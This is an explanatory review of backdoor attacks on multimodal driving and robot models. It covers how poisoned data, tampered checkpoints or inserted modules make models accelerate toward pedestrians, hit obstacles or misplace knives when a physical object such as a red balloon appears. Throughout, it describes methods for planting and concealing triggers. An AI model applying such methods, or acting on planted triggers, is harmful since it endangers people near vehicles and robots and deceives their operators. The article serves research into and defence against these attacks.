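# Backdoors with physical triggers in multimodal models that drive cars and control robots

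## What a backdoor is, and how multimodal models control cars and robots

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model before deployment and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Otherwise the model works normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. A trigger can be almost anything the model receives as input, such as a word in an instruction, a patch of coloured pixels or a mug on a table.

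Much of the early research concerned image classifiers, where a successful attack produces a wrong label. Attacks on multimodal models, which process images and text together, can do more harm because engineers now connect these models to machines. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, and some experimental driving systems use one to recommend the car's next action. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and outputs movement commands for a robot. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor that made a VLM recommend sudden acceleration towards a pedestrian holding a red balloon. The balloon is a physical trigger because it exists in the scene and reaches the model through its sensors, whereas a digital trigger is added to the image file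 or the text after capture.

### Two conditions and one loss

Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, define a backdoor by two inequalities. On clean inputs, the model's error rate must be at most σ. On inputs that contain the trigger, the model must produce the attacker's chosen output at a rate of at least γ. The first condition rules out a model that misbehaves all the time, which its owner would soon notice. The attacker picks σ and γ, so whether a model counts as backdoored depends on those choices.

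One training run can satisfy both conditions. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs lie from the desired ones. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on VLMs, gives a general form, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_c}\big[L_c(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\in D_b}\big[L_b(f_\theta(x'),\,y')\big]$$

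Here θ is the model's parameters, and f_θ(x) is its output on input x, an image with its text. D_c is the set of clean examples, each pairing an input x with the correct output y. D_b is the set of manipulated examples, in which the input x′ contains the trigger and y′ is the output the attacker wants. 𝔼 is the average over a set. L_c and L_b are the losses on D_c and D_b, and λ is the weight given to L_b.

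The first term is ordinary training, and the second rewards the attacker's output. The two terms need not conflict, because the trigger marks which examples belong to which set, so a model that learns to detect it can do well on both. When Ni and colleagues left out the clean examples and trained only on triggered ones, the model gave the dangerous command on 96 to 100% of ordinary images as well.

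For many VLAs, y is an action and each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that action. These losses train a targeted backdoor, which makes the machine carry out a behaviour the attacker chose. An untargeted backdoor only makes the task fail, and its second term is different. In *BadVLA* (2025), an attack on robot policies, that term trains the model to give the correct action a lower probability whenever the trigger appears, regardless of which wrong action replaces it.

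An attacker who runs the training can choose λ and design L_b freely. An attacker who only supplies data can do neither, so for that case *BackdoorVLM* sets λ to 1 and makes the two losses identical. The data supplier can still control the poisoning rate, which is the share of training examples that are manipulated. With M manipulated examples and N clean ones, the rate is M/(N + M). Ordinary training averages over all the examples, so in practice the poisoning rate has much of the effect that λ has in the formula.

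### Three designs for putting a model in control

In many research driving systems, the VLM makes only the high-level decision. It receives a camera image and a fixed question about the safe next action, and outputs text, such as an instruction to slow down for a cyclist. A conventional planner, which runs much faster than the VLM, turns this text into a trajectory and then into control signals. Senna, described in the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), follows this pattern, using a second network to convert the VLM's sentences into trajectories. In *DriveVLM* (2024), the model outputs a rough trajectory, which a classical planner can either refine at high frequency or leave out.

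In this arrangement, a backdoored answer passes through other software before it affects how the car moves. According to *Vision and Language* (2026), safety in such systems depends primarily on the downstream planner. A planner with its own obstacle checks might override an order to accelerate towards a pedestrian, while one that follows instructions would carry it out. Some newer systems skip the verbal decision and predict the trajectory directly from sensor data. *DriveVer* (2026) distinguishes these systems from the decision-making kind.

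A modular robot splits the work differently. Suppose a person asks it to put a cup on a shelf.

1. A language model breaks the request into steps: find the cup, grasp it, find the shelf, let go.
2. A VLM examines the camera image and returns the positions of the cup and the shelf.
3. Separate code converts those positions into coordinates in the arm's workspace and runs the motion routines.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to systems such as SayCan, which used a language model as a high-level planner, and Code as Policies, in which a language model wrote the robot's program. The VLM in this approach doesn't move the arm itself, but if it outputs the wrong object's position and nothing else checks the scene, the arm will go to the wrong place even though its motion control works correctly.

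A VLA folds all of this into one network. A vision encoder turns the camera image into numerical features, a language model combines them with the instruction, and an action decoder produces a command. For a typical single-arm robot the command has seven numbers, in three groups:

$$a = (p,\ r,\ g)$$

The three numbers in p specify how far the gripper should move along each axis, the three in r specify how far it should rotate about each axis, and the single number g specifies whether it should open or close. The robot carries out the command, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats until the task ends, with no planner reviewing the route in between.

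Models differ in how they produce the seven numbers. OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters that most studies attack, divides the range of each number into 256 bins and generates the bins one after another, as a language model generates words. Another common model, π0, uses flow matching, which turns random noise into a smooth sequence of actions in small steps. An, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *FlowHijack* that attacks designed for bins do not carry over directly to flow matching, and they built one that corrupts the early steps. However, Zhou and colleagues backdoored both OpenVLA and π0 by adding manipulated demonstrations to the training data, so flow matching is an obstacle to particular attack methods more than to backdoors in general.

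Many VLAs also predict several commands, called a chunk, from a single image. *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that predict eight commands at a time. The robot receives no new visual guidance while it carries out a chunk, and Li, Yin and colleagues describe this interval as a visual blind spot. A trigger that is in view when the image is taken therefore affects the whole chunk, even if someone removes the trigger a moment later.

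### How the backdoor gets in

Papers on these attacks mostly assume one of three routes, whose plausibility depends on where a developer gets its data and models.

An attacker who poisons training data never has to touch the model. Zhou and colleagues imagine someone who mixes a few manipulated robot demonstrations into a dataset and publishes it online. Anyone who trains a model on that dataset unknowingly plants the backdoor. Robotics is vulnerable to this attack because demonstrations are expensive to collect and laboratories pool them. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection, holds about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions.

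A checkpoint is a saved set of model weights that others can download and use. Tampering with one requires more work from the attacker and less from the victim. An and colleagues assume an attacker who takes an open model, fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller, specific dataset) with a custom loss, and releases the result as a higher-performing variant. Many robots could end up running the same tampered model.

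The third route is a malicious provider. *BadVLA* assumes that a customer who cannot afford to train a large VLA hires an outside service, which can alter the training examples, the loss or the optimisation. Ni and colleagues instead assume that a driving company integrates a VLM from an untrustworthy supplier. These attackers can technically do what the checkpoint attacker can, but the victim has commissioned the model and may therefore trust it more.

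Papers do not sort attacks into these routes consistently. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on robot models, classifies *BadVLA* as data poisoning, but Zhou and colleagues object that *BadVLA* requires full access to the model. The objection is sound, because the attacker in *BadVLA* can rewrite the loss function, which requires more than uploading a dataset.

In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues took a different route from these three by altering 68 bits in the stored weights of a finished model. They did this without retraining the model or having access to its training data, and tested the result in simulation. The attack still requires full knowledge of the weights and some way to flip bits in the machine's memory.

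### Backdoors and adversarial patches

An adversarial patch can look like a backdoor because somebody puts a printed pattern in front of the camera and the robot fails, but it works differently. The attacker computes the pattern by searching for a change to the input that pushes an existing model's output in a harmful direction. This requires no access to training and doesn't change the weights, although the search often requires a copy of the model.

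An attacker plants a backdoor during training, so the trigger can be an ordinary object, such as a mug, that the model has been taught to respond to. A patch has to exploit whatever weaknesses the model already has, which is why patches are often garish. Li, Zhao and colleagues argue that backdoors are therefore better for steering a robot through a long chosen sequence of actions, since training can add a behaviour that the model did not have before.

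In their simulated tests, a patch's effect also depended heavily on the target model. One patch method made OpenVLA fail every task but made SpatialVLA, which encodes actions differently, fail only 39% of them. The *BadVLA* backdoor, triggered by a red mug, made both models fail about 98% of tasks, but its attacker had much more power, having trained each model.

Anydoor, an attack discussed by Ni and colleagues, was introduced as a "test-time backdoor". It combines a special word with an optimised noise pattern. Under the definition used here it is an adversarial attack, because it involves no tampering before deployment.

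### Why a physical trigger is harder to learn

An attacker can make a digital trigger identical every time by pasting the same pixels into the same corner of each training image and again at test time. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) showed in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* that such attacks weaken when the trigger's location or appearance at test time differs from that in the training images.

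A camera always introduces such differences. An object shrinks with distance and changes shape with the viewing angle. Light alters its colour, and a hand or a passing car can hide part of it. The sensor adds errors too, and *Narcissus* (2022) lists shifts in hue and lost pixels among the obstacles. In the printed-sticker tests of *BadCLIP++* (2026), printing blurred the sticker's edges and changed its colours before the camera captured it. Two older backdoors lost much of their effect when the sticker turned or sat off-centre, and a third remained vulnerable to occlusion and lighting.

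Attackers respond by including this variation in training. *DETOUR* (2026), an attack on object detectors, shows the model its trigger at many sizes and positions. In *Detector Collapse* (2024), Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that fixed patterns seldom worked in real scenes, so they switched to natural objects such as a basketball, with varied examples of each. *BadDreamer* (2026), which targets video models for driving, uses a delivery rider in yellow as its trigger, with versions adapted to rain, overcast skies and night.

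A model that recognises a trigger across many appearances may also react to things that resemble it. Zhao and colleagues used a red mug as their trigger, and it cut task success in the simulated scenes to zero. Orange mugs, which were not meant to act as triggers, reduced success to between 65 and 83%. With green mugs it stayed above 94%.

Physical triggers can still be practical. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) showed, with 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, that everyday objects can trigger backdoors in face recognition. In *TrustVLA* (2026), a purple block produced attack success rates above 99% on a real robot arm before the researchers turned on their defence. Triggers are easier to make work on a laboratory bench than on a road, because experimenters can control the camera and the lighting in a laboratory. Some physical triggers don't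 use the camera. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the robot's state as the trigger, such as the position of its joints, which the arm measures with internal sensors.

Many robot papers call a trigger physical even when it is a simulated object, such as a mug. The term is fair because the object sits in the scene and its appearance changes with the viewpoint, but the experiments involve no camera lens, printer or real light.

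### How researchers measure an attack

Most VLA studies use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot-arm tasks with four suites of ten tasks each. An invented example illustrates the basic measures. A robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf, but an attacker has planted a backdoor that makes the arm drop the cup into the sink when a green sponge is on the counter. The training set had 95 clean demonstrations and 5 manipulated ones, a poisoning rate of 5%. Testers then run 200 trials.

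| What the arm does | 100 trials without the sponge | 100 trials with the sponge |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the cup on the shelf | 90 | 10 |
| Drops the cup into the sink | 2 | 70 |
| Fails in some other way | 8 | 20 |

The clean success rate, which is how often the model completes its normal task when no trigger is present, is 90%. The false activation rate, which is the share of trials without the trigger in which the planted behaviour appears, is 2%. The attack success rate is the share of trials with the trigger that count as successful attacks, but papers count these successes differently.

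If only the sink counts, the rate is 70%. If any failure counts, as Li, Zhao and colleagues count it for untargeted attacks, the same trials give 90%. *BadVLA* uses a composite that also needs results from an unmodified model. Suppose that model succeeds in 92 of 100 trials without the sponge and 90 with it. The formula multiplies the proportion of triggered success that the attack removed, 1 − 10/90, by the proportion of clean success that remained, 90/92. The result, which is capped at 100%, is 87% here.

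Counting every failure as a success for the attack can greatly overstate the attack's effect if the robot often fails anyway. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested a printed adversarial patch on a real arm and reported a 42.5% success rate, which was the share of trials the robot failed. But a backdoored model on the same arm failed 40% of its ordinary trials with no trigger in view, so the patch may have added very little.

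The meaning of an attack success rate depends on the type of test as well as the formula. An open-loop test scores a model's outputs on recorded inputs. Ni and colleagues ran this type of test on photographs and driving images, and their attack success rate is the percentage of triggered images for which the VLM recommended the planted action. In a closed-loop test, the outputs move the vehicle or robot, which changes the next input. A wrong command can then lead to a collision, or the model can correct it after receiving the next image. An open-loop rate of 92% means that the model gave the dangerous answer for 92% of the triggered images, but it doesn't show where the car would have gone.

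## From a sticker on a stop sign to a red balloon, 2017 to April 2024

Physical triggers on the road are almost as old as research on backdoors. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector that recognised American traffic signs normally but labelled a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a small sticker on it. They tried three stickers (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower) and digitally added them to the training images. On test images edited the same way, the detector mislabelled 90 to 94% of stop signs with stickers as speed limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was within three percentage points of a normal detector's.

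For the physical test, the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on one stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. That figure is the detector's confidence in one answer, not a success rate, but the test showed that a trigger learned from digital images of a sticker could work with a real sticker. *BackdoorVLM* still uses versions of this attack as baselines.

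Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, put a backdoor into a moving vehicle's lane detection, the software that finds lane boundaries in the camera image. Their trigger was a pair of traffic cones, one upright and one lying down, placed close together in the adjacent lane. Cones are common on roads, so the exact arrangement was meant to stop the backdoor from activating at every roadworks. They manipulated at most 100 of 3,626 training images, adding the cones and redrawing the lane boundary in the wrong direction. On test images with the cones, four types of backdoored detector predicted a direction of travel that was off by 18 to 26 degrees on average, compared with about 3 degrees or less for unmodified models.

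Han and colleagues then tested the attack on a Baidu Apollo autonomous vehicle and a smaller unmanned ground vehicle, in a car park and on an ordinary road. The ground vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn, steered left and hit the trees at the roadside. They documented these tests with pictures and videos rather than a success rate over repeated runs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, later objected that such attacks assume static scenes with fixed viewpoints. Although the vehicle was moving, the criticism has some force because the cones have a fixed shape and position and activate the backdoor only from a certain distance.

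### Editing the images and the answers

A backdoor in a lane detector can only cause errors about lanes, but one in a VLM that recommends a car's next action can produce any instruction that fits in a sentence. In April 2024, Ni and colleagues planted a backdoor that made such a VLM recommend sudden acceleration or braking. They named the attack BadVLMDriver, described it as the first on driving VLMs that an attacker could launch with physical objects, and presented it at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference.

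They took 3,000 front-camera images from nuScenes, a public dataset of driving scenes, and used an image-editing model that follows written instructions to add a traffic cone, a balloon, a football, a rose or a fire hydrant to each one. This saved them from staging and photographing thousands of street scenes. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) had already automated the insertion of trigger objects with generative models, so the attack was new mainly in its target, a model that gives driving advice in words.

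For each edited image, a language model produced a dangerous answer by replacing the safe action in the VLM's original answer with the attacker's choice, leaving most of the other text unchanged. In one example, the original answer recommended stopping for a football in the street because the ball was a hazard to other vehicles. The rewritten answer still called the ball a hazard but concluded that accelerating suddenly would prevent accidents. A model trained on such answers recommends the attacker's chosen action in the same reasonable tone as its ordinary advice.

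When Ni and colleagues used one fixed sentence instead of rewritten answers for every triggered image, the model gave the planted order on 95 to 97% of triggered images but also on 35 to 83% of ordinary ones. They suspect that the model overfitted to the fixed sentence and repeated it whether or not the object was there. A language model with only seven billion parameters did the rewriting about as well as GPT-3.5, which they had used in the main experiments.

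### What the clean twins do

During training, the model saw each edited image and also its clean twin, the same street without the added object and with a normal answer. Ni and colleagues combined the two sets in what they call a blended loss, which in simplified notation is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\alpha \sum_{(x',y')\in D_b} \log p_\theta(y'\mid x') \;-\; (1-\alpha)\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

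As before, D_b is the set of manipulated examples, D_c is the set of clean ones, and x is an image with its question. The model assigns the whole answer y a probability p_θ(y | x), the product of the probabilities of its successive words or word pieces. The negative logarithm is small when this probability is close to 1 and grows as it falls. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how the weight is split between the two sets.

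This is a version of the general loss in the previous section. The two sets have the same size, so dividing the formula by 1 − α gives that loss with λ = α/(1 − α), apart from a constant factor. The two sets count equally at α = 1/2, and the clean examples drop out at α = 1.

Suppose one pair of twins shows a street with and without a balloon. The second term is large if the model recommends sudden acceleration for both images, and the first is large if it recommends slowing down for both. To make both terms small, the model has to give different answers to the two images. The buildings, traffic and weather are the same in both, so it can only tell the images apart by the balloon or by traces of the editing.

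Without the clean twins, every training image comes with an order to accelerate, so the model can reduce the loss by giving that order for any road scene and need not learn to recognize a balloon. This probably explains why the model trained only on triggered images also gave the order on almost every ordinary image. With the football as trigger, it gave the order on 100% of both triggered and ordinary images.

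An attack success rate of 100% therefore doesn't by itself show that the backdoor works, because a backdoor also needs a low error rate on clean inputs, which this model lacks. Ni and colleagues saw a milder form of this effect when they varied α, with false activations becoming more common once the triggered examples had most of the weight.

### Five objects, two orders and two models

They planted the backdoors in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two general-purpose VLMs, and tested them on another 1,000 nuScenes images. Each cell below gives the attack success rate on images with an added trigger, then the false activation rate on the original images, both in per cent.

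| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5, accelerate | MiniGPT-4, accelerate | LLaVA-1.5, brake | MiniGPT-4, brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 87.6 / 1.6 | 66.8 / 0.0 | 89.3 / 3.7 | 74.2 / 2.4 |
| Balloon | 89.5 / 1.1 | 78.7 / 0.0 | 80.4 / 0.3 | 71.0 / 2.9 |
| Football | 65.2 / 0.5 | 66.4 / 0.2 | 70.5 / 1.1 | 67.4 / 3.5 |
| Rose | 70.1 / 1.8 | 60.7 / 0.3 | 67.6 / 1.9 | 57.1 / 2.6 |
| Fire hydrant | 57.8 / 2.1 | 64.7 / 0.0 | 65.3 / 0.9 | 65.2 / 2.3 |

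The attack worked with every combination of object and order, with an average success rate of 74% for LLaVA-1.5 and 67% for MiniGPT-4. Ni and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.5 learned the association better because its language model was trainable, while MiniGPT-4's was frozen. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in other ways, and MiniGPT-4 had a slightly higher success rate when a football or a fire hydrant was the trigger for acceleration.

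The test has a serious weakness because the triggered images used for training and testing came from the same editing pipeline, while the clean images in both sets were unedited. A model could therefore score well by recognising traces of the editing, such as a slight blur or a shift in colour, rather than the object. The researchers concede that the edited images lack realism. A control set in which the same editor adds a harmless object, such as a litter bin, would separate the two explanations, but the published tests don't include one.

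Another problem with the braking results is that ordinary caution may account for some of the successes. Stopping for a football in the street is sensible, and LLaVA-1.5 recommended it in the researchers' example before they rewrote the answer. They don't report how often an unmodified model recommends sudden braking on the triggered images. The acceleration results are better evidence, because a ball or a pedestrian with a balloon is no reason to speed up.

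Some of the objects are also odd choices for a trigger. A single cone would activate the backdoor at roadworks, and a fire hydrant would do so on many American streets, without any attacker nearby. Han and colleagues tried to avoid such accidental activation by requiring two cones in a particular arrangement. Some nuScenes images contain real cones, which could help explain why the cone had the highest false activation rate in the table, 3.7%. Balloons and roses are rarer on the road. Later attacks used other kinds of trigger, such as the graffiti in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

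### The test on real photographs

A photograph of a real balloon contains no traces of the editing model, so the objection to the first test applies less to the second. Ni and colleagues took some of the photographs and found others online. They varied the distance to the object and the number of people and vehicles in view, and every balloon picture showed someone holding the balloon. They tested only LLaVA-1.5.

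| Trigger | Stated number of images | Recommended sudden braking | Recommended sudden acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 25 | 70% | 65% |
| Red balloon | 100 | 70% | 92% |
| Football | 25 | 92% | 92% |

These results are good evidence that the model had learned something about the objects themselves. The football backdoors worked more often on photographs than on edited images, where they had succeeded 65 to 71% of the time. This may be because the editing model sometimes drew a poor football or none at all, which would have counted as a failed attack. The cone backdoors did worse on photographs, falling from almost 90% on edited images to 70% and 65%. The failures shown in the paper come from cluttered scenes, one of them full of bicycles.

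The reported success rates for the cone, 70% and 65%, aren't possible with the stated 25 images, because each image is worth four percentage points. Both rates do fit 20 images, as 14 and 13 successes. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers collected 20 cone images and added five from nuScenes, so they probably calculated the percentages from the first 20 alone. The mismatch is minor, but both 20 and 25 are small samples. With 13 successes in 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 43 to 82%. For the balloon, with 92 successes in 100 photographs, it runs from about 85 to 96%.

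A larger gap is that Ni and colleagues didn't test similar photographs of people without balloons as a control, so they couldn't show that the balloon caused the order to accelerate. They measured false activations only on nuScenes images, which come from cameras mounted on a car. The balloon photographs came from other cameras and often from other kinds of place, such as a motorcycle car park. The low false activation rate on nuScenes makes it unlikely that the model ordered the car to accelerate in every unfamiliar scene, but it doesn't show how often it did so without a balloon.

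These were all open-loop tests, so the model never drove a car. In the demonstrations on the project's website, the model suggests an action and the captions describe collisions that could follow, including one with an unseen child chasing the balloon. The paper's abstract presents the 92% as the rate at which the attack induces sudden acceleration, which a reader could mistake for something a car did. The lane-detection study from two years earlier has stronger evidence of an effect on driving, because its vehicle left the road.

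### Twenty false accelerations an hour

Ni and colleagues argue that the backdoor is stealthy, partly because the model kept its general abilities after the attack. On VQAv2 and GQA, two sets of questions about everyday images, the backdoored versions of LLaVA-1.5 scored within half a percentage point of the original. Those questions don't test driving decisions, so a model could keep its scores and still give strange driving commands. The false activation rate is more relevant. Even a rate as small as the one in the table could lead to repeated false activations, because a driving model makes decisions continually.

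Take the balloon backdoor in LLaVA-1.5 that orders acceleration, with its false activation rate of 1.1%. Suppose that the model makes one decision every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour. The expected number of false orders is then

$$0.011 \times 1{,}800 \approx 20 \text{ per hour}$$

That is one command to accelerate suddenly every three minutes, with no balloon present. The cone backdoor that triggers braking, at 3.7%, would produce about 67 false commands an hour. A test driver would soon notice either problem if the car carried out the commands. A company could find the problem without driving, because a check on 1,000 ordinary road images would produce about 11 commands to accelerate suddenly.

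The two-second interval is an assumption, and real systems vary widely. *AutoMoT* (2026) reports that the driving model OpenEMMA takes 7.7 seconds per decision, which would reduce the expected number of false orders to about five an hour. *DriveVLM* averaged 0.41 seconds on a real vehicle, which would raise the number to almost 100. *FlashDrive* (2026) sped up a driving VLA from 1.4 to 6.6 decisions a second, and the faster speed would mean about 260 false orders an hour at the same error rate. None of these systems contained the backdoor. If the error rate per image stays the same, however, faster models make such a backdoor easier to notice because they give more false orders an hour.

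Successive camera frames are also correlated, because they show nearly the same scene. This changes how false orders are spread over time, but not their expected number. If every decision were independent, the probability of an hour without a false order would be about two in a billion. If false orders instead came in runs of ten, there would be about two runs an hour on average, and roughly one hour in seven would have none, so a short test drive might miss the problem. A planner might smooth over one stray order, but a run of ten would be an instruction to accelerate for 20 seconds.

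The calculation also assumes that the nuScenes images resemble the roads the car drives on. The 1.1% is uncertain too, because a second table, which compares versions of the method, gives a false activation rate of 0.3% for the same combination of model, trigger and order, and a success rate of 83.3% instead of 89.5%. The other three combinations that appear in both tables match exactly. The researchers may have trained this model twice or copied a number wrongly, but the latest version of the paper, from 22 April 2024, doesn't explain the difference. At 0.3%, the expected number of false accelerations falls to about five an hour, which is still a lot for a behaviour meant to stay hidden.

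The backdoor in MiniGPT-4 comes closest to being stealthy. Its false activation rate was 0.0% with the cone, the balloon and the fire hydrant as triggers for acceleration. But a test with no false activations in 1,000 images can't rule out a true rate of up to about 0.3%, which could again mean five an hour. Showing that the rate is below one an hour would take about 5,400 independent images without a false activation. An owner who suspected the backdoor could also remove it by training the model further on clean images, which brought the attack's success rate close to zero in the researchers' own tests on LLaVA-1.5.

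## Backdoors in models that plan for robots, May 2024 to late 2025

The VLM that Ni and colleagues backdoored produced one wrong command from one image. A model that plans for a robot generates a series of steps, so a backdoor can change what the robot sets out to do. The rest of the robot may then carry out the wrong plan correctly.

### Three ways into a planner that reads text

Many early robot planners used a large language model (LLM) that could not process images, so other software described the surroundings in words and the LLM chose what to do based on the description. In *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in three LLMs used this way (GPT-3.5, LLaMA2 and PaLM2) with a set of attacks they called BALD. Their attacker fine-tunes a model for driving or housework and publishes it as a ready-made planner. People would have a reason to download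 one, because fine-tuning greatly improves performance. LLaMA2 picked the correct lane in 42% of simulated motorway scenes before ordinary fine-tuning and in all of them afterwards.

The attacker can then set off the backdoor by one of three routes.

- **A trigger word.** The attacker adds a rare phrase to the description while the system is running. This requires breaking into the system, and an intruder with that much access may not need a backdoor.
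- **A trigger scenario.** The planner misbehaves when the description contains a particular situation, such as a grey rubbish bin in front of the car. The attacker needs no access to the system after the victim installs the model.
- **Poisoned knowledge.** Some planners look up similar past cases in a database and add them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The attacker slips in a few entries that are factually correct but contain the trigger word. When the car meets a matching situation, the database returns one of these entries and the word reaches the planner.

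The planted behaviours were choosing the more dangerous lane, accelerating towards an obstacle and putting a knife on a bed. In the driving tests, the attack success rate is the share of descriptions containing a trigger for which the planner chose the planted action. In the household simulator, it is the share of tasks that ended with the knife on the bed. The ranges below cover the three models, but the household tests used only a GPT model.

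| Route | Lane choice | Street scenes | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trigger scenario | 74–100% | 36–86% | 85% |
| Poisoned knowledge | 95–100% | 35.5% | 100% |

The paper's abstract reports a success rate above 65% and up to 90% for the scenario route, but the rates in its results range from 36% to 100%, and both extremes come from PaLM2.

The figure for poisoned knowledge in street scenes is low because the database search returned a poisoned entry in only 35.5% of cases, which fits 11 of the 31 test scenes. The planner took the planted action every time it received one. A grey bin was too ordinary a cue to bring up the right entry reliably. In the lane-choice test, Jiao and colleagues used a red Mazda CX-5 with its hazard lights on, and with GPT-3.5 the attack then worked every time. This route also requires the attacker to get a tampered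 model adopted and then get entries into the victim's database.

An attacker could put the bin or the Mazda on a real road, so both could serve as physical triggers, but nobody did so in these experiments. The researchers generated street scenes with a bin in a driving simulator and had GPT-4 describe them for the training data. For the tests, they had a language model write the bin into descriptions of real streets, so the planner only had to recognise a phrase. On a real car, a separate vision system would first have to detect the bin and describe it in words close enough to the ones in training.

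The backdoor in the household scenario was even less secret. Its trigger was any task in the kitchen, so an owner would soon discover it. Six of the benchmark's ten tasks involved the kitchen, so the researchers had to build a different test set to measure normal performance. In their demonstration, someone asks the robot to wash the dishes, and it plans to put a plate in the sink and then a knife on the bed.

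### Near misses

A backdoored planner also has to ignore situations that merely resemble the trigger. In the first version of the bin attack, GPT-3.5 accelerated in 94% of the triggered scenes but also in 96% of near misses, scenes that differed from the trigger scenario in some detail. Adding near misses with correct answers to the training data made the model less likely to accelerate in both kinds of scene, which cut false alarms to 10% but also cut attack success to 18%.

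Jiao and colleagues recovered most of the lost attack success by making the planted reasoning follow a visibly different pattern from the ordinary reasoning. The success rate rose to 78%, with false alarms on near misses at 12%. But the different pattern also makes the backdoor easy to notice in the planner's output. In one published example, the output cites a made-up law about grey bins in front of the car before the decision to accelerate, which any reader would find strange.

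The scenario backdoor also made GPT-3.5 less accurate when the trigger was absent. On the lane-choice task without the trigger, the model was right 78% of the time with the scenario backdoor and 99% with the word backdoor, compared with 100% when fine-tuned without a backdoor.

### Poisoned examples in the prompt

For comparison, Jiao and colleagues ran BadChain, an earlier attack that poisons only the worked examples in a model's prompt. It succeeded 6 to 48% of the time against their fine-tuned driving planners. A related approach did much better against general-purpose models not fine-tuned for the task.

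Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, targeted robots whose LLM writes a short program for each request after seeing a few sample programs. They altered some of the samples so that when a request contained an ordinary word such as "slowly", the LLM tended to add a call to a function with a harmless-sounding name. The attacker supplies that function, which makes the robot misbehave only when its camera shows a chosen object.

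The attack depends on both a word in the request and an object in the scene. When both were present, the robot carried out the malicious behaviour in 82.5% of cases on ProgPrompt and 83.3% on VoxPoser, two simulated planning systems. Without the word, about 7% of the programs still contained the planted call.

Liu and colleagues also tested it on a commercial self-driving chassis in a closed test area, with GPT-3.5 translating spoken-style requests into driving commands. They asked the vehicle to go straight slowly and stop behind a cardboard box. With an A4-sized picture of a dog in a helmet beside the route, the vehicle hit the box in eight of ten runs, and in three of those collisions it began to brake in the last half-second. Without the picture, it stopped in time in all ten runs. Camera recordings showed that in the two runs where the attack failed, distance and viewing angle had kept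 the vehicle from recognising the dog.

Ten runs is a small sample, but the difference between eight collisions and none is large, and the test used a moving vehicle. The tests on Jetbot, a small wheeled robot, are harder to interpret. The attack succeeded in 90 to 100% of runs, but the robot also failed in 20 to 25% of runs with no trigger in view.

This attack doesn't change the LLM's weights. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of backdoors in language models, still includes it because the poisoned examples change how the model responds to a trigger. However, much of the danger is in ordinary code. Five Python developers inspected 20 of the generated programs and flagged none, but those programs only called the function whose body contained the harmful lines.

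### A module that renames objects

In *TrojanRobot*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) attacked a modular robot that uses an LLM to plan and a VLM to find objects. They did not change the planner or its prompt. They first posted the paper in November 2024 and had revised it three times by September 2025.

The attacker adds another VLM between the planner and the object finder. It receives the camera image and the list of objects that the planner wants to find. If the trigger object isn't in view, it passes the list on unchanged. If the trigger is there, it alters the list, and the object finder then correctly locates the wrong thing. For a request that names k objects, o₁ to o_k, the three possible alterations are

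$$\begin{aligned}
\text{swap:}\quad & (o_k,\ o_1,\ \dots,\ o_{k-1})\\
\text{stall:}\quad & (o_1,\ o_1,\ \dots,\ o_1)\\
\text{chosen object:}\quad & (o_1,\ \dots,\ o_{k-1},\ o^{*})
\end{aligned}$$

where o* is an object that the attacker picked in advance. Suppose that the user says "put rubbish in bin". After a swap the robot tries to put the bin in the rubbish. After a stall it tries to put the rubbish in the rubbish, so nothing moves. With a chosen object it tries to put the rubbish in whatever the attacker selected, which in the experiments was a person wearing white. Some of these commands are more comical than dangerous, but the same change would send a knife meant for the fruit towards a person.

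Wang and colleagues built the module in two ways. First, they fine-tuned a small open VLM to perform the swap, using a few hundred of their own photographs, half of which showed a yellow CD. Second, they gave GPT-4o hidden instructions without fine-tuning it. The triggers in this second version were a blue block for the swap, a textured pen for the stall and a yellow CD for the chosen object.

They tested the attack on a UR3e, an industrial robot arm, with 18 everyday requests and four object finders. The table shows how often the arm completed its normal tasks before the attack, and how often it carried out the altered command when the trigger was in view. The figures are averages over three runs and come from the January 2025 version of the paper.

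| Object finder | Normal tasks | Swap, fine-tuned module | Swap, GPT-4o | Stall, GPT-4o | Chosen object, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 35% | 15% | 17% | 33% | 19% |
| Qwen-vl-max | 89% | 19% | 50% | 72% | 83% |
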